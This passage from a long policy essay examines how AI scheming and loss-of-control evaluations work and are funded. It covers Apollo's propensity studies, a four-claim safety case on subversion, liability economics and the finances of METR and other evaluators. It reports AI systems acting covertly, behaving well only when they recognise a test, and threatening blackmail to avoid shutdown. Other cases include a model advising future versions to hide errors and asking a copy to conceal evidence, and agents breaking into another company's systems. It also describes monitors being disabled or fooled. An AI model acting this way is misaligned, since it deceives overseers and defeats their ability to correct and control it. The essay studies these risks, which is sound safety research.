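| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

Like an attack success rate, these figures depend on what the testers tried. Apollo wrote the scenarios to elicit covert actions, so 13% is not an estimate of how often o3 acted covertly in ordinary use.

### Models that recognise tests

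A more serious difficulty is that a model may behave well only because it realises it is being tested. Safeguard testers largely avoid this problem, because a filter that blocks a scam email during a test will block the same email after release.

Apollo Research reports that the models in the 2025 study mentioned being evaluated in about 2% of their written reasoning before the training and about 4.5% after it. OpenAI and Apollo found that models were less likely to act covertly when they believed they were in a test, so some of the improvement may have come from models recognising tests more often rather than behaving better. The recognition they wrote down can't explain most of the improvement, since mentions rose by 2.5 percentage points while o3's rate of covert action fell by 12.6. But a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, and nobody knows how often that happened.

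Evaluators have begun to interfere with a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. According to a summary on the LessWrong page of Schoen, who works on scheming at Apollo, AISI's Model Transparency Team used GLM-5 to replicate an Anthropic method that suppresses this recognition by altering a model's internal activity while it runs. An evaluator who can only send requests and read replies cannot use this method.

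Critics have also attacked how researchers design and interpret these tests. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a paper from AISI, compares research on scheming with the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which enthusiastic researchers read too much into anecdotes about chimpanzees using signs. It criticizes many scheming studies for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. A well-known target of such criticism is an Anthropic experiment in which models threatened to reveal a fictional man's affair to avoid being shut down. Its lead author, Aengus Lynch, said in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the researchers kept closing off the model's other options. He defended this as a way to show people what the risks look like, which means the experiment demonstrates capability rather than propensity.

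The Apollo–OpenAI study, which appeared two months after *Lessons from a Chimp*, addresses part of that paper's criticism by reporting rates over many scenarios and comparing the same models before and after training. It does not establish that a negative result is reassuring. Redwood Research argues that existing evidence only weakly supports the claim that current assessments would reveal a dangerous propensity if a model had one. Anthropic and METR have both relied on versions of that claim.

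### Apollo's four claims

In autumn 2026 Apollo set out what a developer would need to show before relying on a model not to scheme. Its proposal takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. An earlier version, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024), allowed a developer to argue that its model was incapable of scheming, that it could not do great harm by scheming, or that control measures would contain it. Apollo's experiments with nudged models a month later weakened the first argument.

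Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) concentrates on subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the measures that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. The developer must be able to make four claims:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming suggest that the model has no propensity to subvert.
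3. The model never attempted subversion while the developer was using it internally.
4. The developer would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

Training records are the main evidence about incentives. A developer might, for example, train a payments program by rewarding it for every invoice it clears, and the program might discover that it can clear more by switching off a fraud check. The training would then reward the program for defeating a control, and a short test of the finished program might not reveal this. Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine the training tasks, rewards, example data, the model's attempts and intermediate versions, and how the developer responded to warning signs. One example of what they might find comes from OpenAI, which reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training that advised future versions to hide errors from users, according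 to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

Evaluators gather evidence of propensity by running scenarios like those in the 2025 study and by having skilled people try to provoke subversion. They must also show that the model did not behave well merely because it recognised the tests. For that, they need at least the model's unedited reasoning, and perhaps access to its internal activity.

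The claim about internal use is the hardest to prove because it contains the word "never". Evaluators would need logs of what the model did for the company's own staff, the alerts its monitors raised, and proof that the monitors covered every place the model ran. They could read only a sample of the logs. If they read n randomly chosen sessions and found no subversion, they could say with 95% confidence that the true rate was below roughly 3/n. After 10,000 clean sessions, the rate could still be 0.03%, or 300 sessions in a million, even if the readers could recognise every attempt. For some models, a developer may be unable to make the claim. METR reports that OpenAI's incidents with GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment, which comes close to subversion as Apollo defines it.

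To support the claim about detection, a developer can run known examples of subversion past its monitors and count how many they catch. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes OpenAI testing its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents. The model's written reasoning must also continue to reflect accurately what the model is doing. METR credits OpenAI with not training against that reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions. Much of the safety case depends on the reasoning being accurate, because clean tests and logs are weak evidence if the model could have planned subversion without anyone noticing.

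A conventional evaluation shortly before release could cover only part of this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst dangers arise while a developer uses a model internally, often long before release, and that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo would do some of the embedded work it recommends, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But METR also wrote in June that nobody without deep access to internal systems could check whether models were learning to evade monitoring.

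### Cost and access compared with safeguard testing

Evaluators publish very little about what their work costs. The comparison below gives the figures that are public and marks the others as unknown.

| | Safeguard testing | Autonomy | AI R&D | Scheming propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Six people for four months in one embedded pilot; otherwise unknown |
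| Human baselines | None | Skilled people timed on the tasks | The same timings, or trials with and without AI | None |
| Computing cost | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Access | A customer's access, safeguards on | Model without safeguards, raw reasoning | The same, plus information from the developer | Raw reasoning; training and usage records for the full safety case |
| Repeatability | Good for old attacks, poor for new ones | Good until models outgrow the tasks or cheat | Limited, because the result is partly a judgement | Weakened when models recognise the tests |
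| Repair | Usually | No | No | Sometimes |

The figure for staff time comes from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which announced that a team of six would examine the four claims inside OpenAI. That is two person-years of work for a single developer. Apollo gave no price, and the tests it runs from outside presumably take much less staff time.

Human baselines are a large cost specific to capability tests. If three people each attempt 20 tasks that take 20 hours, the evaluator must pay for 1,200 hours of skilled work, or 30 working weeks. It can reuse the timings for every model it tests afterwards, so the cost per model falls as long as the tasks stay hard enough. But as models become more autonomous, evaluators need longer tasks, which also take longer to time.

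Computing is also expensive. Chen and colleagues report that evaluating several AI agents on one benchmark, ExploitBench, cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits, not counting the engineers who set up and maintain the equipment. This figure gives only a rough sense of scale for METR's and Apollo's costs, because ExploitBench is not one of their tests. That amount is significant for a small nonprofit but trivial for a company that trains frontier models.

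Some scheming research can use a cheaper arrangement, in which outsiders search for bad behaviour without seeing a company's training records. Alongside its 2025 study, OpenAI announced a $500,000 public red-teaming challenge, similar to the competitions that safeguard-testing firms run.

An evaluator with deep access gives up some independence. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the model's raw reasoning, answers to a questionnaire about risk, and a version of the model without its usual safeguards. In return, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A safeguard tester needs little confidential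 information of this kind, but its contract may still restrict publication.

To a client, the most important difference between the two kinds of testing is probably how much each helps it repair the model. A time horizon of 11 hours, unlike a jailbreak transcript, doesn't point to a fault, so the developer can only tighten security or restrict the model's use. Scheming is a fault, but Apollo Research notes that one instance can have many causes, so the developer may still not know what to change.

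Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it. Apollo later compared that version with the one Anthropic released, and reported in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* that the rate of scheming had halved in scenarios where nobody gave the model a goal or a nudge, but had not changed significantly when the instructions strongly pushed a goal. Apollo remains unsure whether its advice was right or too cautious.

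## Why a developer pays for one test and not another

A developer deciding whether to buy a test compares the price with its own likely gain, which may be much smaller than the gain to everyone. People give several explanations for weak demand for loss-of-control evaluation: the harm would fall on outsiders, rival developers would share the benefit, nobody could fix any flaw the test found, or the developer would rather not know about it. A short formula helps separate these explanations.

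### The value of a test to its buyer

Let q be the chance that a test finds a flaw, and r the share of the loss that a repair would then prevent. L is the total loss to expect from the flaw if nobody repairs it, counting harm to everyone. The developer bears a share s of L, through lawsuits, lost customers or damage to its own systems. K is what the test is worth for sales or compliance whatever it finds, for example because a corporate customer asks for an outside report. Then:

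Value to the developer = q·r·s·L + K

Averted loss to everyone = q·r·L

A developer that cares only about money will buy a test if it is worth more to the developer than its price. Real developers also have other motives. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) often treats AI companies as if they cared only about profit, but calls this a kind of worst case, because the people who run and work for these companies also care about the effects of their products.

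A hypothetical developer sells a chatbot to businesses and has promised to compensate them if an attacker tricks the chatbot into revealing their customers' records, so the developer pays a firm to test the chatbot's safeguards by attacking them. A second test looks for signs that a new model would evade its monitors and take over computers outside the company.

| | Safeguard test | Loss-of-control test | Same test, larger share of the loss |
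|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a flaw (q) | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Share of loss that repair prevents (r) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total loss (L) | $10 million | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Developer's share (s) | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Sales or compliance value (K) | $1 million | 0 | 0 |
| **Value to the developer** | **$4.36 million** | **$1 million** | **$5 million** |
| Averted loss to everyone | $4.2 million | $100 million | $100 million |
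| Price | $0.5 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Does the developer buy? | Yes | No | Yes |

The loss-of-control test would avert losses worth fifty times its price, but it would save the developer itself only $1 million. The developer would buy the test if it bore more than 2% of the loss, if q or r more than doubled, or if the test brought in more than $1 million of business. I chose these numbers to put the test near the break-even point. Nobody knows where a real test would fall, because nobody can confidently estimate q or L for a catastrophe that has never happened.

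For the safeguard test, K alone is twice the price. The developer would buy that test even if it were certain to find nothing, so buying it doesn't prove that a developer is worried about the flaw.

Because q and r appear in both lines of the formula, a test that rarely finds anything, or finds only flaws that nobody can repair, is worth less to the public as well as to the developer. These two quantities can explain why a developer spends little on a test, but it is s and K that explain why it would refuse a test that is well worth the money to society.

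A test can also cost a developer money by delaying a release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. If the developer bears 5% of the loss, the loss-of-control test is worth $3 million more than its fee, and a three-day delay at $1 million a day would cancel that gain. The cost of delay depends on how much being first matters. Askell and colleagues note that late entrants sometimes do better, because they can learn from the leader's research and know more about the market.

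Even when a developer wants a test, it may run the test itself. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and classified 68% of them as internal.

### Harm that falls on outsiders

The law often makes whoever causes harm pay for it, which should raise s. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) explains why it may not raise s enough. In the model, a company spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The level of care that is best for society minimises x + p(x)·h. But the company can't pay more than its assets, y, and its victims sue only with probability g (Shavell uses q). It therefore minimises x + p(x)·g·min(h, y), and takes too little care whenever g is below 1 or the harm exceeds its assets.

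The developer's share of the loss is then s = g·min(h, y)/h. For an invented developer with $50 billion in assets and a 50% chance of facing a suit, it works out as follows:

| Harm (h) | Developer's expected payment | Developer's share (s) |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.5 billion | 50% |
| $50 billion | $25 billion | 50% |
| $500 billion | $25 billion | 5% |
| $5 trillion | $25 billion | 0.5% |

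Once the harm exceeds the developer's assets, further harm costs the developer nothing. A test that might avert a $5 trillion disaster is worth no more to it than one with the same chance of averting a $50 billion disaster. This is the strongest reason to expect developers to underpay for loss-of-control evaluation, since the worst harms it addresses are too large for any company to pay for.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. J. Mark Ramseyer argues that something similar happened in Japan, where Tokyo Electric built its Fukushima reactors as it did because it would never have had to pay the full cost of a meltdown. That motive is hard to prove, but there was a limit on what the company could lose.

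Victims may also fail to sue because they can't trace the harm to its source or because many people each suffer a little of it. Shavell had health and environmental risks in mind, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the same reasoning to AI. If a model copied itself to rented computers and stole from people online, its victims might never learn which company had trained it.

Insurance could restore some of the incentive to test, because an insurer that covers the whole loss has a reason to demand tests before it sets a premium. But a company that can't pay for all the harm it might do has less reason to insure. In Shavell's example, when someone with $30,000 buys cover for a $100,000 liability, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses the victims would otherwise have borne. The insurer must also be able to check precautions. Staff training is harder to check than a safety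 device, and a model's propensity to scheme is probably harder still. Some insurers would rather not cover AI at all. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) cites recent efforts by major insurers to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies.

The developer's incentive also depends on the legal standard. Under strict liability, a company pays whenever it causes harm, and better care only makes harm less likely. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care owes nothing even if an accident follows, which Shavell shows gives it a stronger incentive to take care. Suppose a court would treat the invented loss-of-control test, followed by a reasonable attempt at repair, as proper care. The developer would then escape liability even if the repair failed, so its expected saving would be at least q·s·L, or $5 million, instead of $1 million,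 and it would buy the test. But a court would need to know what counts as proper testing, and evaluators haven't agreed on that.

Even full liability may not be enough if developers are optimistic. In a model by Guerreiro and colleagues, not yet peer-reviewed, a developer decides whether to release an algorithm to everyone or try it on a limited group first. The developer counts only its own exposure to outside harm, and it believes that harm is less likely than the rest of society does. Making it pay for all the harm it causes gives the right result only if it and society hold the same beliefs. In the invented loss-of-control example, if s were 1, the test would be worth $100 million to a developer that put the chance of finding a flaw at 1 in 20. It would be worth only $1 million to a developer that put the chance at 1 in 2,000, which would therefore refuse to pay $2 million for it.

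### What customers pay for

In principle, customers could raise K by preferring models that had passed more tests, which would make up for weak liability. Miles Brundage, whose organisation AVERI promotes AI auditing, makes a similar argument in Fathom's *Congressional Briefing*: "Trust unlocks adoption." He adds that leading companies often score best on both capability and safety benchmarks. This doesn't show that safety testing brings in customers, because the leading companies also have more money to spend on both.

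Customers have much more reason to pay for their own safety than for a stranger's. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, people pay less for an algorithm they expect to harm them, but their fears about its effects on others don't affect the price. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of Volkswagen cars that might have had faulty brakes. Drivers want good brakes for their own safety, and those brakes happen to protect pedestrians too. A business that buys a chatbot similarly wants to know that attackers can't extract its customer records, but it has no comparable reason to pay extra for evidence that the model wouldn't attack somebody else's computers.

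Customers may also be unable to judge the evidence. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluation scores as stand-ins for abilities that customers can't assess directly. A customer who can't tell a thorough scheming evaluation from a superficial one will pay no more for a model that has passed the thorough one, so the developer has a commercial reason to buy the cheaper one. The same is true of safeguard testing, though customers can at least try a few jailbreaks themselves. Legal duties to test can raise K where customers don't.

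### Methods that rivals can use

When an evaluator publishes a new method, every developer can use it, including those that paid nothing. Suppose five developers are training similar models and each would gain $1 million from a working loss-of-control test. Together they would gain $5 million, but no single developer would pay the $2 million it takes to develop the method. Each does better by waiting for another to pay. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would also deal with this problem.

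The explanation is less useful for distinguishing the two kinds of testing. Testers can often learn something about one company's filter from an attack that defeats another's, yet safeguard-testing firms do well commercially by keeping their attacks private and selling access to one client after another. An evaluator of scheming could do the same with its scenarios, and would have a scientific justification, since models may learn from published ones. But it would lose some of the outside scrutiny that a young field needs. Much of the shared benefit therefore comes from evaluators' choice to publish, which donors may reasonably want to fund.

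### Flaws without a repair and unwelcome findings

If nobody knows how to fix a flaw, as may happen with scheming, r is close to zero and a test has little value beyond K. The developer can still limit the damage by restricting or withholding the model. Withholding a dangerous model might prevent nearly the whole loss, but the developer would give up its income, which can cost far more than the test.

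The formula uses a single r for everyone, so it probably understates the public value of a bad result that the developer can't act on. A government could still prepare for an incident, and a hospital could decide not to use the model.

A developer may also avoid a test because it prefers not to know the result. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) discusses liability for harmful model outputs, such as falsehoods about real people. Some kinds of liability require that the company acted at least recklessly, and the paper suggests that developers might try to avoid these by not inquiring into what their models say. The same reasoning could apply to tests for scheming, since a developer that has commissioned an evaluation and received a bad result can no longer claim ignorance.

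In the formula, this makes K negative. With a 5% share of the loss, the loss-of-control test is worth $5 million to the developer, but the developer would no longer pay $2 million for it if the expected legal and reputational cost of a bad result were more than $3 million. A safeguard test carries less of this risk because the developer can usually report the flaw and the repair together, whereas an unrepaired flaw stays on the record. Depending on the legal standard, a company can benefit from testing, as under a negligence rule, or from staying ignorant, as under a recklessness rule.

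### Leicht on the assurance market and attention

*The AI Eval Political Economy*, a post by the policy writer Anton Leicht from around the time of OpenAI's o1 model (2024), makes the most direct case that the market leaves a gap. Leicht distinguishes safety-focused evaluations from commercial assurance services, which cover "a narrower band of capabilities and risks". He says companies buy assurance because it serves their short-term interests, while the broader evaluations need political support, either through grants and government contracts or through rules that tie obligations to the results. He credits safety-minded donors with keeping evaluators in business in the early years and letting them study more distant risks that the assurance market couldn't cover.

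Leicht also argues that journalists, company founders and social media users like to hear that a model can do something frightening, while a careful measurement of how often it does so is harder to communicate. He estimates that the headline is almost as good when the behaviour occurs at a rate of 1% as at 50%, so an evaluator that spends months establishing the true rate gets little extra attention. Developers also benefit from frightening results, because evidence that a model can plan or scheme is also evidence that it is powerful. They can favour such results when they decide which evaluators get access and what goes into a system card.

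These two arguments partly conflict. If alarming results are good publicity, K is positive for some loss-of-control tests, and developers should be willing to pay for them. Slow, careful measurement of propensity would still be underfunded, even if other loss-of-control tests were not. Leicht also observes that developers were releasing models regardless of what evaluators found. A test that changes nothing has an r of zero, so a developer's only reason to pay for it is publicity.

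Leicht argues from incentives and gives no figures on what developers bought or promoted. Dave and colleagues built a simulation of AI developers, evaluators, customers, funders and the media, in which negative coverage leads more of a developer's users to look for an alternative. The researchers wrote that effect into the simulation, so the simulation can't confirm Leicht's account of the press, and they offer their results only as hypotheses. OpenAI's 2025 study with Apollo Research is later evidence against Leicht, because it produced the kind of detailed propensity result he thought would attract little interest.

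Harmony Intelligence, a small testing company, fits his account better. A year after co-founding it, Pour (2024) wrote in *Third-Party Evals* that its four research engineers worked exclusively on evaluations, red teaming and audits for catastrophic risks, with a large focus on autonomy and cyber. The company had worked with two leading AI developers, a government and a research funder. Pour complained that testing was still voluntary, and wanted some of it to be mandatory so that developers would have a reason to prioritise it. Five months later, the company raised $3 million to develop cyber defences, according to Mitchell (2025) in *Harmony raises USD $3 million to boost AI cyber defences*. By then it called itself a maker of defensive AI products, though it still listed testing AI systems among its work.

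The change of emphasis is what one would expect if Leicht is right, since many companies fear cyberattacks but few will pay to learn whether a model might one day act on its own. But the founders may have preferred to build products, and one company isn't enough to establish a trend.

### Losses inside the company

Developers now run AI agents throughout their own businesses, so an agent that acts against its instructions may damage the developer first. It could corrupt the company's software, leak its plans or spoil months of research. In the invented loss-of-control test, by contrast, nearly all the harm would fall on outsiders. Even when an agent harms somebody else, the developer may have to stop work. OpenAI, for example, stopped some of its training after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

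Suppose the loss-of-control test would also reveal whether the model might sabotage the developer's own software. If sabotage would cost $200 million and the developer would bear 90% of that, the test is worth another 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.9 × $200 million, or $1.8 million, to the developer. This raises the test's value to the developer from $1 million to $2.8 million, so the developer buys it for $2 million. The public also gets $100 million of protection, which it would not have had if the test were still worth only $1 million to the developer.

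This is a good reason to expect more private spending on loss-of-control evaluation as developers give their agents more to do. That spending would not necessarily produce the evaluation the public needs. A developer worried about its software will favour tests of sabotage in the workplace, and might learn little about what the model would do after escaping.

The law may also hold a developer more responsible for its own agents than for its customers' crimes. A developer can blame a customer who misuses its model, but it may have nobody else to blame when its own agent does harm. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes putting this difference into law. Developers that joined its proposed scheme would be protected from tort claims (private lawsuits over harm) arising from users' misuse, but would remain liable if a model they were using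 internally escaped and harmed others. Under such a law, s could be higher for some loss-of-control failures than for misuse, the reverse of the two invented cases. Developers might still buy misuse testing to meet the scheme's conditions and gain its legal protection.

Another reply is that monitoring tools can be sold to many businesses. A company bears most of the loss when its AI agent deletes its records, so it has a good reason to pay for software that catches the agent in time. Apollo Research offers a monitoring product. Income from such products could subsidise research that no client would buy, but it could also draw an evaluator's best staff towards product work.

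### Biological misuse as a hard case

If developers neglect loss-of-control evaluation because outsiders would bear the losses, we would expect them to neglect some misuse testing too. Almost nobody harmed by a biological weapon would be a customer of the company whose model helped to make it. The damage could exceed any developer's assets, and investigators might never establish that the attacker used AI. So s in the formula is tiny, as it is for a model that escapes and attacks strangers.

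Much smaller kinds of misuse raise the same problem. When a fraudster uses a chatbot to write emails in a bank's name, the bank's customers lose the money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of sexual images made without the subject's consent, which harm the victims rather than the developer. Askell and colleagues make a similar point about facial recognition, which governments and companies could use to violate privacy or suppress political speech. A company might want to prevent this but lose money on safeguards unless the law required them or made the company liable. Microsoft called for regulation of facial recognition for this reason.

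The invented safeguard test had a high s because the developer had promised to compensate its business customers. If the test concerned scam emails instead, and the developer bore 5% of the same $10 million loss, the averted loss would be worth only $210,000 to it. The developer would then pay $500,000 for the test only if it had a sales or compliance reason to do so. Sorting failures by who suffers from them gives a different division of the field:

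| | Harm mostly to the developer or its customers | Harm mostly to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | An attacker tricks a company's chatbot into revealing its records | A person makes a biological weapon with a model's help |
| Loss of control | An agent destroys the software of the company using it | A model escapes and attacks other people's computers |

On this view, clients have good reason to pay for tests of both failures on the left, and donors or governments may have to pay for tests of both on the right. The common claim exaggerates the difference between misuse and loss of control by comparing the upper left with the lower right.

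Developers do spend money on countering biological misuse, however, including on the protections that several added to new models in 2025. Legal duties, fear of public blame and concern for human life may all contribute, though the formula includes only the first two. The formula also provides a possible reason specific to safeguards, which is that their flaws are easier to find and repair. If the loss-of-control test kept its $10 billion loss and 1% share but had the safeguard test's chances of finding and repairing a flaw, its value to the developer would rise from $1 million to $42 million. A biological filter that testers can break and engineers can fix may therefore be worth testing even to a selfish developer, while an equally dangerous propensity to scheme is not, because nobody can reliably find or remove it.

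It is harder to establish whether developers pay outside evaluators for this biological work. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* covers only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose, and a system card that mentions a biological test may not show who paid for it. If developers buy many of these tests, then a market can form even when the harm would fall on third parties. Otherwise, developers are leaving others to pay for testing one of the gravest kinds of misuse.

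## Philanthropic and government money for loss-of-control evaluation

Donors and governments care about harm to people outside AI companies, so they have a reason to pay for tests that developers won't buy. Donors now fund a good deal of loss-of-control evaluation, and METR, the best-known recipient, has raised money faster than it can hire. Government spending is harder to trace, but much of what is visible concerns weapons and cyberattacks.

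### METR's donors and its refusal of payment

Donations provide nearly all of METR's income. Its listed supporters include The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED; foundations such as Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and The Pew Charitable Trusts; individuals from the trading firm Jane Street; and funds that pool gifts from many people, run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. AISI is also on the list, so some of the money is public. METR is also paid under a small contract with the European AI Office, which enforces the European Union's rules on general-purpose models.

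METR's first large sum came through The Audacious Project. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research organisation RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities, and about $17 million of that was for METR. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) asked for about $5 million each for work on capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring in 2026. By August 2026, METR had secured commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to Business Standard.

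A commitment is a promise of money that donors may pay out over several years. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubles the six-month figure to get "annualized" commitments of $142 million. This is a misleading guide to METR's budget, because nothing suggests that donors will promise as much every six months.

METR takes no money from AI companies, and its *Why donate?* also rules out gifts from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. The rule used to be looser. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a forum appeal apparently from 2025, METR's founder Beth Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of developers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers.

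Developers give METR free tokens, the units of text they normally charge for when someone uses a model. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Barnes's appeal listed these free tokens among METR's conflicting incentives. If a developer stopped giving it tokens, METR could now afford to buy many, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model or to a model's raw reasoning, which only the developer can grant.

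METR refuses payment from developers, so its reliance on donors is poor evidence that developers wouldn't pay. In September 2026 Anthropic said it would pay the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. It was also in talks for METR to take part in the same kind of work using METR's own funding, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Donors were therefore preparing to fund the kind of work that at least one developer was willing to pay for.

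### What the donations buy

In spring 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report. METR examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for donors, explains that METR asked what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. These questions are close to the three conditions for loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

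METR assessed capability with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It assessed propensity mainly from incidents described in system cards, incidents that companies reported to it privately, and cases of models cheating on METR's own tests. It gave little weight to propensity benchmarks and staged demonstrations. Incidents from ordinary use largely avoid the problem of models recognising a test, but outsiders learn about many of them only if the company notices and reports them.

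To assess the safeguards, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, METR believes the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered his or her notes and brainstorming, as they can cover a model's written reasoning. METR concluded that the same attack would be very hard for current models.

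METR judged that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going if the company had seriously tried to shut it down. It expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

A safeguard-testing firm would struggle to sell this work to one client, because the assessment covers four rivals and anyone can read the published version. Donations also pay for Hawk, METR's software for running large numbers of evaluations. METR has released Hawk for others to use, and the intended users include at least one government unit, so no single developer has much reason to fund it.

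According to METR's *Updates* page, one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee reported in October 2026 that they had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

### Staff and access as limits

METR's staff has grown much more slowly than its funds. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* counted 20 employees in 2024, and The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* counted 30 in April 2026. Barnes told Business Insider that METR had raised substantial funding and that its problem was hiring enough researchers, not money. At the time, it had around 35 employees and advertised salaries of up to $503,000. Business Standard's account places her remark before the $71 million, so a lack of money is even less likely to explain the slow hiring now.

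In the earlier appeal, Barnes had written that fundraising did constrain recruitment "to some degree", because METR competes for staff with developers that were raising pay steeply. The two statements are compatible because more money lets METR offer higher salaries but doesn't quickly increase the number of people who can do the work. If METR paid all 35 employees its highest advertised salary, payroll would be about $17.6 million a year, and $71 million would cover it for four years. This estimate leaves out computing and other costs, but it probably overstates most employees' pay.

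The shortage matters more as evaluators move inside companies. In October 2026, Anthropic gave a six-person METR team employee-level access. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He says they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Teams of the same size at all four companies in the Frontier Risk Report would require 24 people, about two-thirds of METR's staff when Barnes spoke.

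Even with enough people, METR can study and publish only what a developer allows. In November 2026 it reported on 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and its best guess that Anthropic's use of its own AI caused about 80% of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including the majority of the evidence that METR found most convincing, and a larger budget for METR would not have changed that. METR conceded that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than they should.

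### Apollo and smaller evaluators

Apollo Research started with much less money. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023, when Apollo was a new organisation planning to study whether models are deceptive. Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, later gave it $2,178,700 for general support. The two grants total about $3.7 million, roughly a twentieth of what donors promised METR in six months of 2026.

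Apollo Research started on grants, but it planned to charge clients even before it took on investors. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* argues that evaluators deserve fair compensation, and says that Apollo generally asks clients to pay market value for its work. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result, and it refuses grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, outside the evaluation contracts. Staff with a financial interest in a company must stay out of its evaluation.

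For smaller groups, money may still be the main limit. Founders Pledge, which directs donations to charities, describes grants of $500,000 to a team at the nonprofit FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research for a six-month task force. FAR.AI's grant is slightly less than the top salary METR advertises for one person. Both grants pay for tests of manipulation. In one such test, FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused when directly asked to. Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. The problem was a repairable failure of safeguards, so it was closer to misuse than to loss of control. A small grant for finding a repairable fault may accomplish more than the same amount added to METR's funds.

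### Dependence on a few donors

Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, relies heavily on one donor, Coefficient Giving. It worked with METR on MirrorCode, an autonomy benchmark in which agents must recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, $3.3 million earlier that year and nearly $8.6 million in 2025. Of this, $2.74 million went to a public tracker of data centres rather than to evaluation. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding it, Epoch would have to shrink or find new donors quickly.

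METR has a wider range of supporters, but its list of them doesn't give amounts, so the largest donor's share is unclear. Many of the donors may also think alike. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* links three of them, Longview Philanthropy, Effektiv Spenden and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to use resources for good and has given great weight to the dangers of AI. Donors who share one view of those dangers may overlook the same risks, and they may all stop giving if that view changes.

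### METR's independence

Effective altruism has links to both Anthropic and METR, and these links became the subject of a public dispute in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had named METR as an example of an organisation that could supply embedded evaluators. Critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replied that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. This reply covers payments from Anthropic but not from its outside investors.

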